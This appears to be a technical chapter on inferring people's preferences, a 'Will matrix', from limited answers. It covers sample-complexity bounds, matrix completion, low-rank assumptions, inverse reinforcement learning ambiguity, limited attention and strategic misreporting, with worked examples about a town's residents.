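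Any combination of answers to the first two questions is possible. But if he prefers the original plan in both, or rejects it in both, he must do the same in the third, which leaves only six of the eight combinations. Some combination is impossible for any three questions, so the VC dimension is 2. When nothing connects the items, every combination of answers is possible for any number of questions, and the VC dimension is infinite.

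For a class with finite VC dimension, Chambers and colleagues calculate how many questions are enough to estimate the true preference to within a chosen distance η, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number grows no faster than (1/r²)·ln(1/δ), where r measures how easily choices distinguish the true preference from any that is at least η away. If the true preference agrees with 90% of Bashir's choices, and every preference at least η away agrees with at most 85% of them, then r is at least 0.05. Halving that gap to 0.025 would quadruple the bound.

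The number of features matters here too, because r can shrink very quickly as η does. For preferences between lotteries with d prizes, when the chance of a mistake stays clearly below one half, the bound grows like 1/η^(8(d − 1)). Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about 65,000 with three prizes and by about 5 × 10²¹ with ten. Because these are upper bounds, far fewer questions may be enough in practice. The formulas leave out a constant factor, so they do not give an actual number of questions.

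### Convergence and finite guarantees

Convergence describes what happens as the number of answers grows without end. It doesn't mean that any finite number of answers will reveal the whole preference exactly. With n choices between two options, there are at most 2ⁿ possible sets of answers, and a fixed method can give at most one estimate for each. The ratio between Bashir's weights for parks and buses could take infinitely many values, so the method can be exactly right for at most 2ⁿ of them.

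Recovering a person's will exactly from finitely many answers requires stronger assumptions. If the interviewer knows that Bashir has one of 1,000 particular wills, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions may be enough to find out which. If his entry for each item is a fixed number plus a weighted sum of 100 features of the item, and he can report entries exactly, then 101 answers, which take 17 minutes, determine his entry for every item on the infinite list.

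A guarantee of approximate recovery also requires restricting the class of possible preferences in advance. If Bashir's entries obey the speed limit, the interviewer can calculate the worst-case error before asking anything. But no finite number of choices gives a useful guarantee if the interviewer assumes only that his preference is locally strict.

Bashir's answers cannot prove such a restriction, because his will might change sharply between two items the interviewer asked about. They can refute a particular speed limit, for example if his entries for two similar items are too far apart, but no finite set of answers can refute the weaker assumption that some speed limit exists. Kübler and colleagues similarly note that their result about purchases depends on a condition that finite data cannot test. The interviewer therefore needs some other reason to accept the restriction, perhaps from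 what is known about how people form judgments or from other people's answers.

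## Filling in missing answers from the answers of others

If people's wills have something in common, an observer can work out some of Bashir's entries from Anna's and Carmen's answers. Konya and colleagues rely on this when they allow an exception to their argument. The exception covers an infinite Will matrix whose rank levels off as the list of items grows. The rank is the smallest number of factors that determine every entry as a weighted sum.

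### A table completed by hand

Suppose a single factor, how much a person wants less traffic, explains everything three people think about transport. Anna has 1 on this factor, Bashir −0.5 and Carmen 0.5. Each item has a number too: 0.8 for a centre without cars, 0.4 for free buses and −0.6 for a new ring road. Every entry is the person's number times the item's number, so the table has rank one. An observer knows the rank but has seen only five answers:

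| | No cars in the centre | Free buses | New ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.4 | ? |
| Bashir | ? | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Carmen | ? | ? | −0.3 |

In a table like this, each row is a multiple of every other row. Bashir's answer on buses is −0.5 times Anna's, so his entry for cars must be −0.4 and Anna's entry for the ring road −0.6. Carmen's answer on the ring road is half of Anna's, so her other entries are 0.4 and 0.2. Filling gaps from a known or assumed rank is called matrix completion.

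Four answers would not have been enough. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that a table of rank r with n₁ rows and n₂ columns contains r(n₁ + n₂ − r) independent quantities, which here is 5. Five answers in the wrong places would also have failed. For example, if Anna and Bashir had each answered about cars and buses, and Carmen only about cars, their answers would not have determined the ring road's column.

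The earlier table of town plans, with three people and four items, has rank 3, the highest possible with three rows, so knowing its rank would not help fill in any missing entry.

### Choosing among the tables that fit

Usually nobody knows the rank in advance. An obvious approach is to pick the lowest-rank table that agrees with all the answers, but that table is extremely hard to compute. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, put the practical limit at around ten rows.

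*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) opens with the example of a half-finished survey and studies minimising the nuclear norm as a workable substitute for minimising the rank. Any table is a sum of rank-one patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The rank is the number of patterns whose strength isn't zero, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths. Minimising the nuclear norm is much easier because the problem is convex, so a computer that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the lowest value.

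In a two-by-two table with three entries of 0.5 and one missing, filling in 0 gives a nuclear norm of 1.12, filling in 0.5 gives 1, and filling in 1 gives 1.5. The minimum is at 0.5, which is also the value that gives the table rank one.

The substitute can fill in the wrong answer. If the top row is 0.2 and 0.4 and the bottom row starts with 0.4, rank one requires the last entry to be 0.8, which gives a nuclear norm of 1. But an entry of 0.2 lowers the norm to 0.8, so the method fills in 0.2. Candès and Recht proved that such failures become rare in large tables if enough answers are known, in random places, and the factors are spread widely over people and items.

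### How many answers each person would give

Candès and Recht showed that, for most tables with n rows, n columns and a low enough rank r, about n^1.2 · r · log n randomly chosen answers are enough to recover every entry exactly. For higher ranks, the exponent of n rises to 1.25. Candès and Tao then argued that any method needs about n · r · log n answers, and that minimising the nuclear norm succeeds with only a few more factors of log n.

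The logarithm arises because answers placed at random miss some people entirely. Suppose 8 billion people give ten answers each on average, scattered at random over the whole table. About 360,000 people would then have given no answers, and no method could fill in their rows. The expected number of such people falls to one only when the average reaches the natural logarithm of n, about 22.8.

The number of answers needed is multiplied by r because an answer may give no information about the factor that matters to a person. In Candès and Tao's example, people and items fall into r separate blocks, and each person cares only about the items in one block. With 100 blocks, only one random answer in 100 is informative, so people have to give 100 times as many.

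Later proofs reduced the number of answers known to be enough. *Lecture notes on non-convex algorithms for low-rank matrix recovery* (Waldspurger, 2021) presents a 2015 theorem by Chen whose formula includes the squared logarithm of n. *Leave-one-out Approach for Matrix Completion* (Ding and Chen, 2018) replaces one of those two logarithms with a logarithm of r. The table applies these formulas to 8 billion people, 8 billion items and rank 100, leaving out the constants and assuming the factors are spread as evenly as possible.

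| Formula for the whole table | Answers per person | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent quantities, 2nr − r² | 200 | 33 minutes |
| Needed with random placement, nr log n (Candès and Tao) | 2,300 | 6.3 hours |
| Enough, nr log r log n (Ding and Chen) | 10,500 | 29 hours |
| Enough, 2nr log² n (Waldspurger) | 104,000 | 12 days |
| Enough, n^1.25 · r log n (Candès and Recht) | 680,000 | 79 days |
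| Enough, nr² log² n (Candès and Tao) | 5.2 million | 20 months |
| Enough, nr log⁶ n (Candès and Tao) | 14 billion | longer than the whole row |

The last formula requires more answers than the table has entries, so it gives no useful bound for a table of this size. It improves on the formula above it only when the rank is much higher. The 6.3 hours is far less than the 34 lifetimes that people would need to answer everything, but it is still about 17 times what the average participant in Bowling Green gave.

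*Optimal Matrix Completion* (Hariri, 2026) closed the gap between the formulas with a computer-checked proof that a multiple of nr log n answers is enough as well as necessary. However, the constant in the proof is 2³⁸, or about 275 billion. For 8 billion people, this requires some 80,000 times as many answers as the matrix has entries, so the guarantee only starts to apply at around 10¹⁵ people.

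Hariri also corrected the wording of the lower bound, which Candès and Tao had stated for fixed pairs of tables, and proved that with too few answers every method gets some table wrong about half the time. The constant in this bound is 1/16, so it rules out only surveys with fewer than about 143 answers each. The hours and days in the table therefore show how the requirement grows but are unsuitable for planning a survey.

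### Answers in chosen places

Random placement requires more answers than necessary. If people's answers are exact, organisers can reach the minimum of 200 answers each by choosing who answers which items. Everyone answers the same 100 core items and 100 others, which are shared out so that each remaining item gets 100 answers. If the core items collectively reflect all 100 factors, every other item's column is a weighted sum of the core columns. The 100 answers in that column then determine its 100 weights, as long as the people who gave them are different enough from one another. The weights and the core answers give everyone else's entries in that column.

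Answers on real websites are not scattered uniformly at random, although *Matrix Completion from General Deterministic Sampling Patterns* (2023) points out that most of the theory assumes they are. On Polis, early visitors never see later ideas, and people decide when to stop. If the people who skip an item feel differently about it from those who answer, the completed column can be wrong even when the rank is right.

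### Errors and rounded answers

Exact recovery also requires exact answers. Suppose Anna had answered 0.3 on free buses instead of 0.4. The same steps would then put Bashir's entry for cars at −0.53 instead of −0.4, and Anna's for the ring road at −0.45 instead of −0.6. If she had answered 0.1, Bashir's entry for cars would be −1.6, which is outside the scale.

Larger tables offer more protection, because many answers bear on each factor. According to *Matrix Completion Survey* (2025), minimising the nuclear norm is stable to noise, meaning that limited errors in the answers cause limited errors in the completed table. This stability supports only approximate recovery. People who reverse themselves on one contested question in eight, as they did in the kidney studies, would not supply the data that theorems about exact recovery assume.

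Clicks cause a different problem, because "agree" and "disagree" hide how strongly a person feels. Suppose Anna accepts a bus fare of up to €1, Bashir up to €2 and Carmen up to €3, and a website asks whether each fare is acceptable:

| | €1 | €2 | €3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bashir | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Carmen | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A will can be simple even when the table of clicks doesn't have low rank. Here, one number per person explains every answer, but the table has rank 3. With 1,000 people who have 1,000 different limits, and a fare matching each limit, it would have rank 1,000. A method that looks for low rank would find little structure to use, even though a person who accepts €2 will obviously accept €1.

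### Wants that concern one person

Konya and colleagues give "Alice feels no back pain" as one example of an item. Suppose Alice's entry is 1 and everyone else is indifferent, with an entry of 0. If each person answers 2,300 random items, the chance that Alice gets this one is about 1 in 3.5 million. About 2,300 other people will get it and answer 0, and any sensible method will then fill in 0 for Alice, which is wrong by 1.

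Candès and Recht describe the same difficulty with a table that is all zeros except for a single 1. An observer who sees a random 90% of its entries still has a 10% chance of seeing only zeros.

The theorems exclude such tables by requiring incoherence, which means that no factor may be concentrated on a few people or items. The concentration is measured by a number μ, which is 1 when the factors are spread evenly and n/r when a factor belongs to one person alone. The number of answers needed is proportional to μ. With 8 billion people and rank 100, Alice's item raises μ from 1 to 80 million, so the number of answers needed per person rises from 2,300 to 180 billion, over 20 times the number of items.

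The easy remedy for Alice is to ask her. *Infinite families of graphs and stable completion of arbitrary matrices, Part I* (2025) cites a proof that any table of rank r can be completed from about rn log² n answers if the sampling favours the rows and columns where the factors are concentrated. But observers would have to know which rows and columns those are. That is simple when the item contains a name. It is much harder with "The footbridge closes at midnight", which might matter only to one nurse who walks home from a late shift.

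Private wants also raise the rank. If each of 8 billion people has an item like Alice's, those items alone form a table with 1s along the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, which has rank 8 billion. The estimate of more than 30 lifetimes by Konya and colleagues assumes that everyone contributes one unique item, and many of those items could well be private.

Organisers could replace all these items with one, "I feel no back pain", to which nearly everybody would agree. The column would then be easy to complete. However, a future in which Alice recovers and Bashir doesn't fits that item for her but not for him. The formula for scoring futures would therefore need a separate fit for each person, and somebody would have to work out each one.

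### Columns that nobody has answered

A table's rank can't exceed its number of rows, so with 8 billion people it is at most 8 billion, however many items there are. Adding items never lowers the rank, so for any fixed population it must level off. Konya and colleagues' condition is therefore always met, which suggests that it cannot be enough.

A small example shows why. Suppose the table about traffic gains the item "The river has a footbridge", which nobody has answered, and its rank stays at one. If Anna's entry is x, then Bashir's is −0.5x and Carmen's is 0.5x. The observer knows that Carmen agrees with Anna, half as strongly, and that Bashir disagrees with both. But x could be 1 or −1, so the observer can't tell who wants the bridge.

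One answer from any of the three would settle it. With rank 100, a new item needs 100 answers from a suitable range of people, which takes about 17 minutes of human time in total, compared with about 2,500 years to ask all 8 billion people. But finitely many answers reach only finitely many columns, so if the list of items is infinite, infinitely many columns have no answers and can't be recovered even approximately.

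Konya and colleagues also suggest that a limit on the rank would give the matrix a finite encoding. Rank 100 does reduce each person's row to 100 numbers, but each item also needs its own 100 numbers, so an infinite list of items has a finite encoding only if some rule generates those numbers.

Such a rule exists if an item's content fixes its factors. The ring road's −0.6, for instance, might follow from its length and the traffic it would carry. *Sample-efficient inductive matrix completion with noise and inexact side-information* (2026) analyses tables in which the observer already knows some features of every row and column. The only unknown is a smaller table that links the two sets of features. With 20 features for each person and 100 for each item, this table has 2,000 entries, however many people and items there are. Finitely many exact answers could then determine an infinite Will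 matrix, but most of the information would come from the rule linking content to factors. If the items are sentences, a language model might supply their features.

### Whether wills have low rank

All of this assumes a rank of about 100 or some other manageable number. Candès and Recht offer little support for this assumption, saying only that it is "commonly believed" that a few factors shape a person's tastes.

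*Why Are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* (Udell and Townsend, 2017) offers a general explanation. In its model, each person and each item has a hidden list of traits, which may be very long, and each entry in the table is a smooth function of the two lists. A table's approximate rank is the lowest rank of any table that differs from it by no more than a chosen error in any entry. Udell and Townsend proved that in their model the approximate rank grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, and concluded that this holds "no matter how many genres or topics generate the data".

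If so, researchers should be careful about interpreting low rank. A table of film ratings could appear to depend on ten factors when viewers were responding to a thousand traits.

But Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, showed that the conclusion goes further than the proof supports. The bound on the rank involves the square of constants that depend on the number of traits, m. In the proof, these constants grow at least as fast as m^m, which is already 10 billion for ten traits. Budzinskiy found a better bound, but it still grows exponentially with m.

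The number of traits drops out of the bound for three narrower classes of function:

- The entry depends on how well the traits match. Each of the person's traits is multiplied by the item's corresponding trait, the products are added up, and a smooth function turns the total into the entry.
- The entry depends smoothly on the squared distance between the person and the item, as when people like a policy less the further it is from their ideal.
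- The entry depends only on the difference between the person's position and the item's, through a "positive-definite" function. Bell-shaped curves are the standard example.

Udell and Townsend tested their theory on simulated tables with 1,000 traits, and the rank did grow slowly. Budzinskiy explains that this happened because the simulation placed people and items on a sphere. There, the function used in the simulation depends only on how well the traits match, so it belongs to the first class.

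Some opinions plausibly work like this, especially those that depend on distance from an ideal. But a person may want free buses only if taxes stay low, and want low taxes only if the hospital stays open. When traits can combine this freely, there is no general reason to expect low rank.

Even in the favourable classes, the ranks are low only compared with the size of the table. For the simplest function in the first class and an error of 0.1, Budzinskiy's bound is 21,713 for a table with 100,000 rows and columns and 38,291 for one with a billion. The same formula gives about 42,000 for 8 billion. The bound is no better than the obvious limit below 18,964 rows and columns, so it doesn't help with tables as small as those from the Bowling Green conversations. Candès and Tao's formula implies that a table with a rank of exactly 42,000 would need about 960,000 random answers from each person,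 which would take 111 days without sleep.

If the number of traits is fixed, the approximate rank eventually stops growing. This is the closest these results come to the levelling-off Konya and colleagues had in mind, at a number that could be far below the population. It depends on new items never bringing in new traits, but people may have had no trait that bore on data centres before anyone had thought of a data centre.

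An observer also may not be able to find a low-rank approximation even when one exists. The theorem behind Budzinskiy's figures also applies to the table of 8 billion private wants, so some table with a rank of about 42,000 matches every entry to within 0.1. But 2,300 random answers from each person would reveal only about 2,300 of the 8 billion 1s. The other answers would all be 0 and wouldn't indicate where the remaining 1s are.

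### What a sample can show about the rest

Measured ranks of real tables of opinions would be better evidence than theory. Udell and Townsend experimented only on simulated tables, and they note that approximate rank is probably very hard to compute even when every entry is known. Most entries in tables of real votes are missing, which limits what anyone could measure.

The next table shows how tight the limit is for datasets the size of the Polis and Community Notes ones described earlier. The middle column gives the highest rank at which there are at least as many answers as independent quantities. The last column gives the rank that the nr log n formula allows when the answers are randomly placed, again without its constant.

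| | Highest rank by counting | Rank with random placement |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling Green, earlier | 79 | 14 |
| Bowling Green, 2025 | 88 | 14 |
| Community Notes, to July 2024 | 34 | 4 |
| Community Notes, larger dataset | 43 | 5 |

If the full table for Bowling Green in 2025 had rank 100, the million votes cast could not determine it, even if every vote were an exact number. A model with five or ten factors fitted to such data may predict well, but the small number of factors partly reflects how little each person answered. Community Notes has far more answers, but the highest rank they could determine is lower because they are spread over so many more people and notes.

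An incomplete set of answers can rule out a low rank but can never prove one. In a table of rank one, any four entries where two rows cross two columns must fit the pattern of multiples, so four answers that break the pattern rule out rank one. The five answers about traffic fit a table of rank one in which Carmen's entry for cars is 0.4, but they also fit a table of rank 2 in which that entry is −0.4 and the others are unchanged.

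Organisers can test a completed table by asking people some of the questions whose answers were predicted. Suppose they choose 1,000 predicted entries at random from the table of 8 billion people and 8 billion items, and every prediction is within 0.2 of the person's actual answer. They could then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all predicted entries are further off than that. This is strong evidence about the typical entry, provided the choice was random and did not depend on which questions people felt like answering. An infinite list has no typical entry in this sense, because nobody can draw from it so that every entry is equally likely.

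The test is a much weaker check on the entries that matter most to particular people. If everyone has one private want like Alice's, those wants make up one in every 8 billion entries. The chance that the 1,000 tested entries include any of them is about 1 in 8 million, so a method that got all of them wrong would almost certainly pass.

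## Why the same choices fit different wants

Even if an observer knew exactly how everyone would vote on every item, the observer would still have to infer what the voters want, and the votes might not be enough to determine that.

The town is voting on a law to keep the library open in the evenings. Bashir values the evening hours at 0.2 and a tax rise at −0.5. He is 90% sure that the law would raise his taxes, but parking fees would in fact cover the whole cost. Given what he believes, the law is worth 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.5) = −0.25 to him, so he votes against it. Carmen and Anna vote the same way for other reasons.

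| | Value of evening opening | Value of a tax rise | Believed chance of a tax rise | How the person votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bashir | 0.2 | −0.5 | 90% | For whatever seems better |
| Carmen | −0.25 | 0 | 0% | For whatever seems better |
| Anna | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0% | Misreads the ballot and votes the wrong way |

Only Carmen wants the library to close early. If the town repeated the vote a thousand times without changing anything else, the three would keep giving the same answer.

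Konya and colleagues require voters to understand what their votes will do, which rules out Anna's vote but not Bashir's. He knows that voting against the law makes it less likely to pass, but he is mistaken about what else would come with the law. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when each item describes one feature of a future and people have to guess the rest.

### Choice and belief

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen gave an example of how beliefs affect choices. A guest would rather have tea with a distant acquaintance than leave, but leaves if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest likes tea as much as before, but the offer has changed what the guest believes about the acquaintance. Sen also argued that people sometimes follow a moral or social rule instead of doing what they would prefer, so a choice may not show a preference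 even when the person's beliefs are correct.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only when combined with assumptions about beliefs. He uses the example of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, so it would be a mistake to infer that he preferred death to a life with her.

Johanna Thoma replied to this kind of criticism in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She accepts that economists must take some account of how choosers see their options, but argues that they can still treat preferences as patterns in behaviour. On this view, Romeo chose between death and a life without Juliet, and Bashir chose between the present opening hours and longer hours with a 90% chance of higher taxes. His vote reveals his preference between those two. This is a good defence of the economists' method, but the Will matrix needs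 an entry for evening opening itself, and an observer can't get that from the vote without finding out what Bashir believes.

One could instead define the will as people's final judgments, mistaken or not, which would make Bashir's entry negative. That definition is consistent, but the entry would be a poor guide to action, because Bashir would support the same opening hours if the law came with a tax guarantee he trusted.

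Two research fields, dynamic discrete choice in economics and inverse reinforcement learning in computer science, try to separate what people want from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that both usually assume people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. The separation matters most for predicting what people will do when conditions change. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so past behaviour gives little direct evidence about how people would respond to a lower tax. Researchers estimated what car owners want and used the estimates to simulate the effects of different tax rates.

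### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Even if an observer knows someone's beliefs and how they make decisions, different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in situation s, and let β be the weight a person gives to next year compared with this year. Choose any number Φ(s) for each situation and define a new reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (the expected value of Φ in the next situation)

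The added terms are called shaping terms. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that someone with reward r′ takes every action exactly as often as someone with reward r. The proof covers people who choose somewhat at random but favour actions with higher long-run value.

Suppose a person lives in either the town centre or the suburbs and decides each year whether to move. Let β be 0.5, and let Φ be −4 for the centre and 0 for the suburbs.

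| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre | 1 | 1 − 4 + 2 = −1 |
| Leave the centre | 0 | 0 − 4 − 0 = −4 |
| Stay in the suburbs | 0 | 0 |
| Move into the centre | 0 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |

The first reward describes a person who enjoys living in the centre, and the second describes a person who dislikes living there but likes moving in and hates moving out. Both people stay in the centre in about 79% of the years they begin there, and move in from the suburbs in about 59% of the years they begin in the suburbs. Someone who watched them for a lifetime could not tell them apart, but a council allocating permanent homes should put the first in the centre and the second in the suburbs.

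Kang also reports the converse, which Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002. If two rewards produce the same behaviour in this model, they differ only by shaping terms. An observer who has the right β and knows how actions lead from one situation to another therefore knows exactly what ambiguity remains.

### A planner for every reward

Observers usually don't know how a person turns wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this process a planner. A planner takes a reward and produces behaviour, and it includes the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The paper assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

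Any reward can then fit the behaviour, because there is always some planner that turns it into that behaviour. Four explanations of Bashir's votes show how little this rules out:

- He wants nothing in particular, and his planner produces these votes whatever he wants.
- He wants only to cast exactly the votes he casts, and he always does what he wants.
- He wants to avoid casting exactly these votes, and he always does the opposite of what he wants.
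- He wants the reverse of everything he seems to want, and his planner reverses it again.

The usual response to so many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the Kolmogorov complexity of the planner and reward together, which is the length of the shortest program that produces both. The first three explanations are close to the simplest possible, because any explanation has to reproduce the votes and these three add almost nothing else. The fourth only adds two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so it is about as complex. An observer who prefers simpler explanations therefore still cannot tell whether Bashir wants something or its opposite.

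These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the first three. They argue that it would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sign problem does not depend on this conjecture.

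*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, compares explanations that fit the same choices to two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data could change the theories' relative probability, and anyone who only wants predictions can use either. But a system that acts on people's wants needs the right explanation, because opposite rewards call for opposite actions.

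People often agree when they judge one another's wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. A system can still learn about wants, but whoever builds it has to choose some of the assumptions.

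Later researchers have mostly assumed a particular kind of planner and studied what its behaviour leaves unknown about its rewards. Many people discount the future hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that such people's behaviour does not generally reveal enough about their rewards to identify what would be best for them to do. This is worse than the ambiguity about shaping, which leaves the best course of action unchanged as long as the environment stays the same.

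People may also still be learning what they like. Suppose Carmen tries the bus, the tram and a bicycle, then settles on the tram. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that a learner's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. Under that assumption, an observer can learn that the tram is best, but no method can reliably estimate how much better it is.

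An observer can learn more if Carmen keeps choosing each option at a rate that depends on how much she likes it, and her own estimates converge to the truth. If she eventually takes the tram on 70% of days and the bus on 20%, the standard model measures how much more she likes the tram than the bus as ln(70/20) divided by a number for how consistently she picks what she prefers. The result is 1.25 if that number is 1 and 0.63 if it is 2, so the observer can calculate the difference from her choices only if they already know how consistent she is.

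### Limited attention

An evenly split vote may mean that two plans are almost equally good, or that one is much better but few people noticed why. Xing studies this problem with a formula for the log-odds of a vote, the natural logarithm of the votes for one option divided by the votes for the other. A 60% majority has log-odds of about 0.4, and an 88% majority about 2. The formula is:

log-odds = default + attention × true difference

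The true difference is how much better the person would judge one option to be after considering everything relevant. Attention is zero or more and can vary between questions. The default covers influences such as habit and the order and format of the options. The formula is an assumption motivated by the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of looking more closely against the effort, and attention is higher when information takes less effort to process.

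If attention is the same for every question and there are no defaults, the votes reveal everyone's true ranking. Uneven attention can reverse the ranking inferred from the votes. In Xing's example, the true values of options A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A repairs the sewers, B plants trees and C does nothing. The benefits of trees are easier to see than those of sewers. The last column below shows the result of fitting the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method that gives each option one score and predicts votes from the differences between scores.

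| | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Votes for the better option | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Every majority is correct, but the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A (sewers), 1.11 for B (trees) and 0 for C, so the model ranks trees above sewers. Trees overtake sewers because of their big win over C. Collecting more votes makes these scores more precise but doesn't correct the ranking.

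If one score per option can explain the votes, the log-odds around any loop must add up to zero. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no such scores explain these votes. But votes that pass this test can still misrepresent what people want. For example, if people habitually favour familiar options, the scores will include that familiarity and the loops can still add up to zero.

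Xing also proved that votes alone cannot separate true differences, attention and defaults. For any true values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. The 60% vote for A over B fits a true difference of 1 with attention of 0.4 and no default. It also fits a true difference of −1 with the same attention and a default of 0.8. If the observer can rule out defaults, a majority shows which option is better, though not by how much.

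Low attention also increases the number of votes needed. Suppose there is no default, the observer knows the level of attention, and the true difference is either 1 or −1. To identify the sign with at most a 5% chance of error, the observer needs at least 4 independent votes if attention is 1, about 325 if it is 0.1, and about 32,400 if it is 0.01. If attention is zero, no number of votes is enough. These minimums apply to any method, even one that chooses each question after seeing earlier answers. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the votes needed, so organisers may learn more from a few well-informed voters than from many hurried ones.

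Xing tested for loops in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. Loops that no set of scores could explain accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with only sampling noise. Noise alone would produce a share this large less than 1% of the time.

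The votes therefore don't fit one score per chatbot, but the misfit is small, about 0.0013 bits per vote after allowing for noise. It is only weak evidence about attention, because the data combine different people and questions, which can create loops by itself. Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakened the result (p = 0.06). The estimated misfit was largest for coding questions and absent for mathematical ones, although mathematical answers can also be hard to check.

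A simpler task in the same paper provides better evidence that people differ in this way. In it, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and the same difference between the bars affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. Eyesight or effort could explain this as well as attention, but an observer would be wrong to assume that everyone responded equally.

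### Reasons to misreport

Konya and colleagues want every vote to have an effect on the future, which can give people a reason to answer falsely.

In the earlier example with seven voters, b beat a by 9 points to 8 when voters gave two points to their first choice and one to their second. Now suppose two of the four voters who prefer a, then b, then c put b last on their ballots. Option a wins with 8 points, against 7 for b and 6 for c. An observer who took these ballots at face value would wrongly conclude that both voters prefer c to b.

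Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that such opportunities are almost unavoidable. Suppose a voting rule involves no chance and can produce at least three different winners, and voters may have any ranking of the options. Then either one voter always gets their way, or someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. Gibbard's version also covers ratings and other kinds of ballot, so letting people express how strongly they want each option does not avoid the problem.

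The theorem does not show that misreporting is common. Voters may not know enough about other people's votes to benefit from it, and in a large vote one false answer will rarely matter. The theorem also does not apply if the possible preferences are limited in certain ways. For example, if everyone has an ideal size for the car-free zone and likes other sizes less the further they are from it, the town can choose the median of the ideal sizes, and nobody can bring the result closer to their own ideal by lying.

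With only two options, people have no reason to lie in an ordinary majority vote, but they do if the vote adds up strengths of preference. Anna, Bashir and Carmen's entries for "No tax rise" are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to a tie. If Bashir reports 1 instead of 0.5, his side wins. Anna can restore the tie by reporting −1. The column then still shows who is for and against, but no longer how strongly they feel.

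Adding chance to a vote can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose people rank all the options, and the town then picks two at random and adopts whichever one more people rank higher. A voter's ranking of b and c matters only if the town picks those two, so the voter gains nothing by misstating it. With the seven voters, a would win two-thirds of the time. The organisers would get honest rankings, but they would have to accept b the other third of the time, even though a majority prefers a.

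Developers who train AI on human ratings face the same trade-off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes work on training methods that remove the incentive to misreport but somewhat reduce the quality of the resulting system. A worldwide record of the will would be harder to protect from misreporting, because many institutions would use the same answers, and a rule that makes honest answers the best strategy for one decision may not do so for several.

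### Questions that separate the explanations

Organisers can rule out some of these explanations by changing what they ask. Each remedy below depends on its own assumption.

| Remedy | What it can separate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Varied environments | Rewards that differ by shaping terms | The person's wants and planner stay the same |
| Anchor questions | Different levels and scales of reward | The anchor has a known or shared meaning |
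| Measured beliefs | Dislike of an option from false beliefs about it | People report beliefs accurately and use them in a known way |
| Asking for reasons | Different considerations behind the same vote | People know their reasons and state them honestly |

If the two people who move between the centre and the suburbs each had to choose one permanent home, the first would choose the centre and the second the suburbs. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing someone in enough different environments resolves this kind of ambiguity if the person always acts optimally, but may not help if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

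Organisers can also vary attention, such as by giving some voters a longer briefing. If the briefing raises attention and leaves the default unchanged, the log-odds will move in the direction of the true difference. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B after a short briefing, but only 45% do after a long one. According to Xing's formula, B is then the better option, and the original majority was due to a default. This inference fails if the briefing is slanted, because a slanted briefing also changes the default.

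Comparisons show which option a person prefers, but not whether either is any good. Rawat gives the example of an engine that the owner can keep or replace. Comparisons show that keeping it is better by 1.5 at low mileage and by 0.7 at high mileage. Adding 10 to the value of both options would not change any comparison.

One solution is to fix the value of one action in each situation, which Kang calls an anchor. If an observer knows that leaving the centre and staying in the suburbs are both worth 0, only the original reward in the housing example fits the person's choices. But the anchor has to be right. If leaving is actually worth -4 to the person, an observer who assumes it is worth 0 will conclude that they enjoy living in the centre when they dislike it.

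Anchors can also show how much people disagree. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the values for each option follow a bell curve with its own average and spread. Doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every comparison unchanged, so comparisons can't reveal either one. Fang and colleagues proved that two yes-or-no questions about each option are enough, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good.

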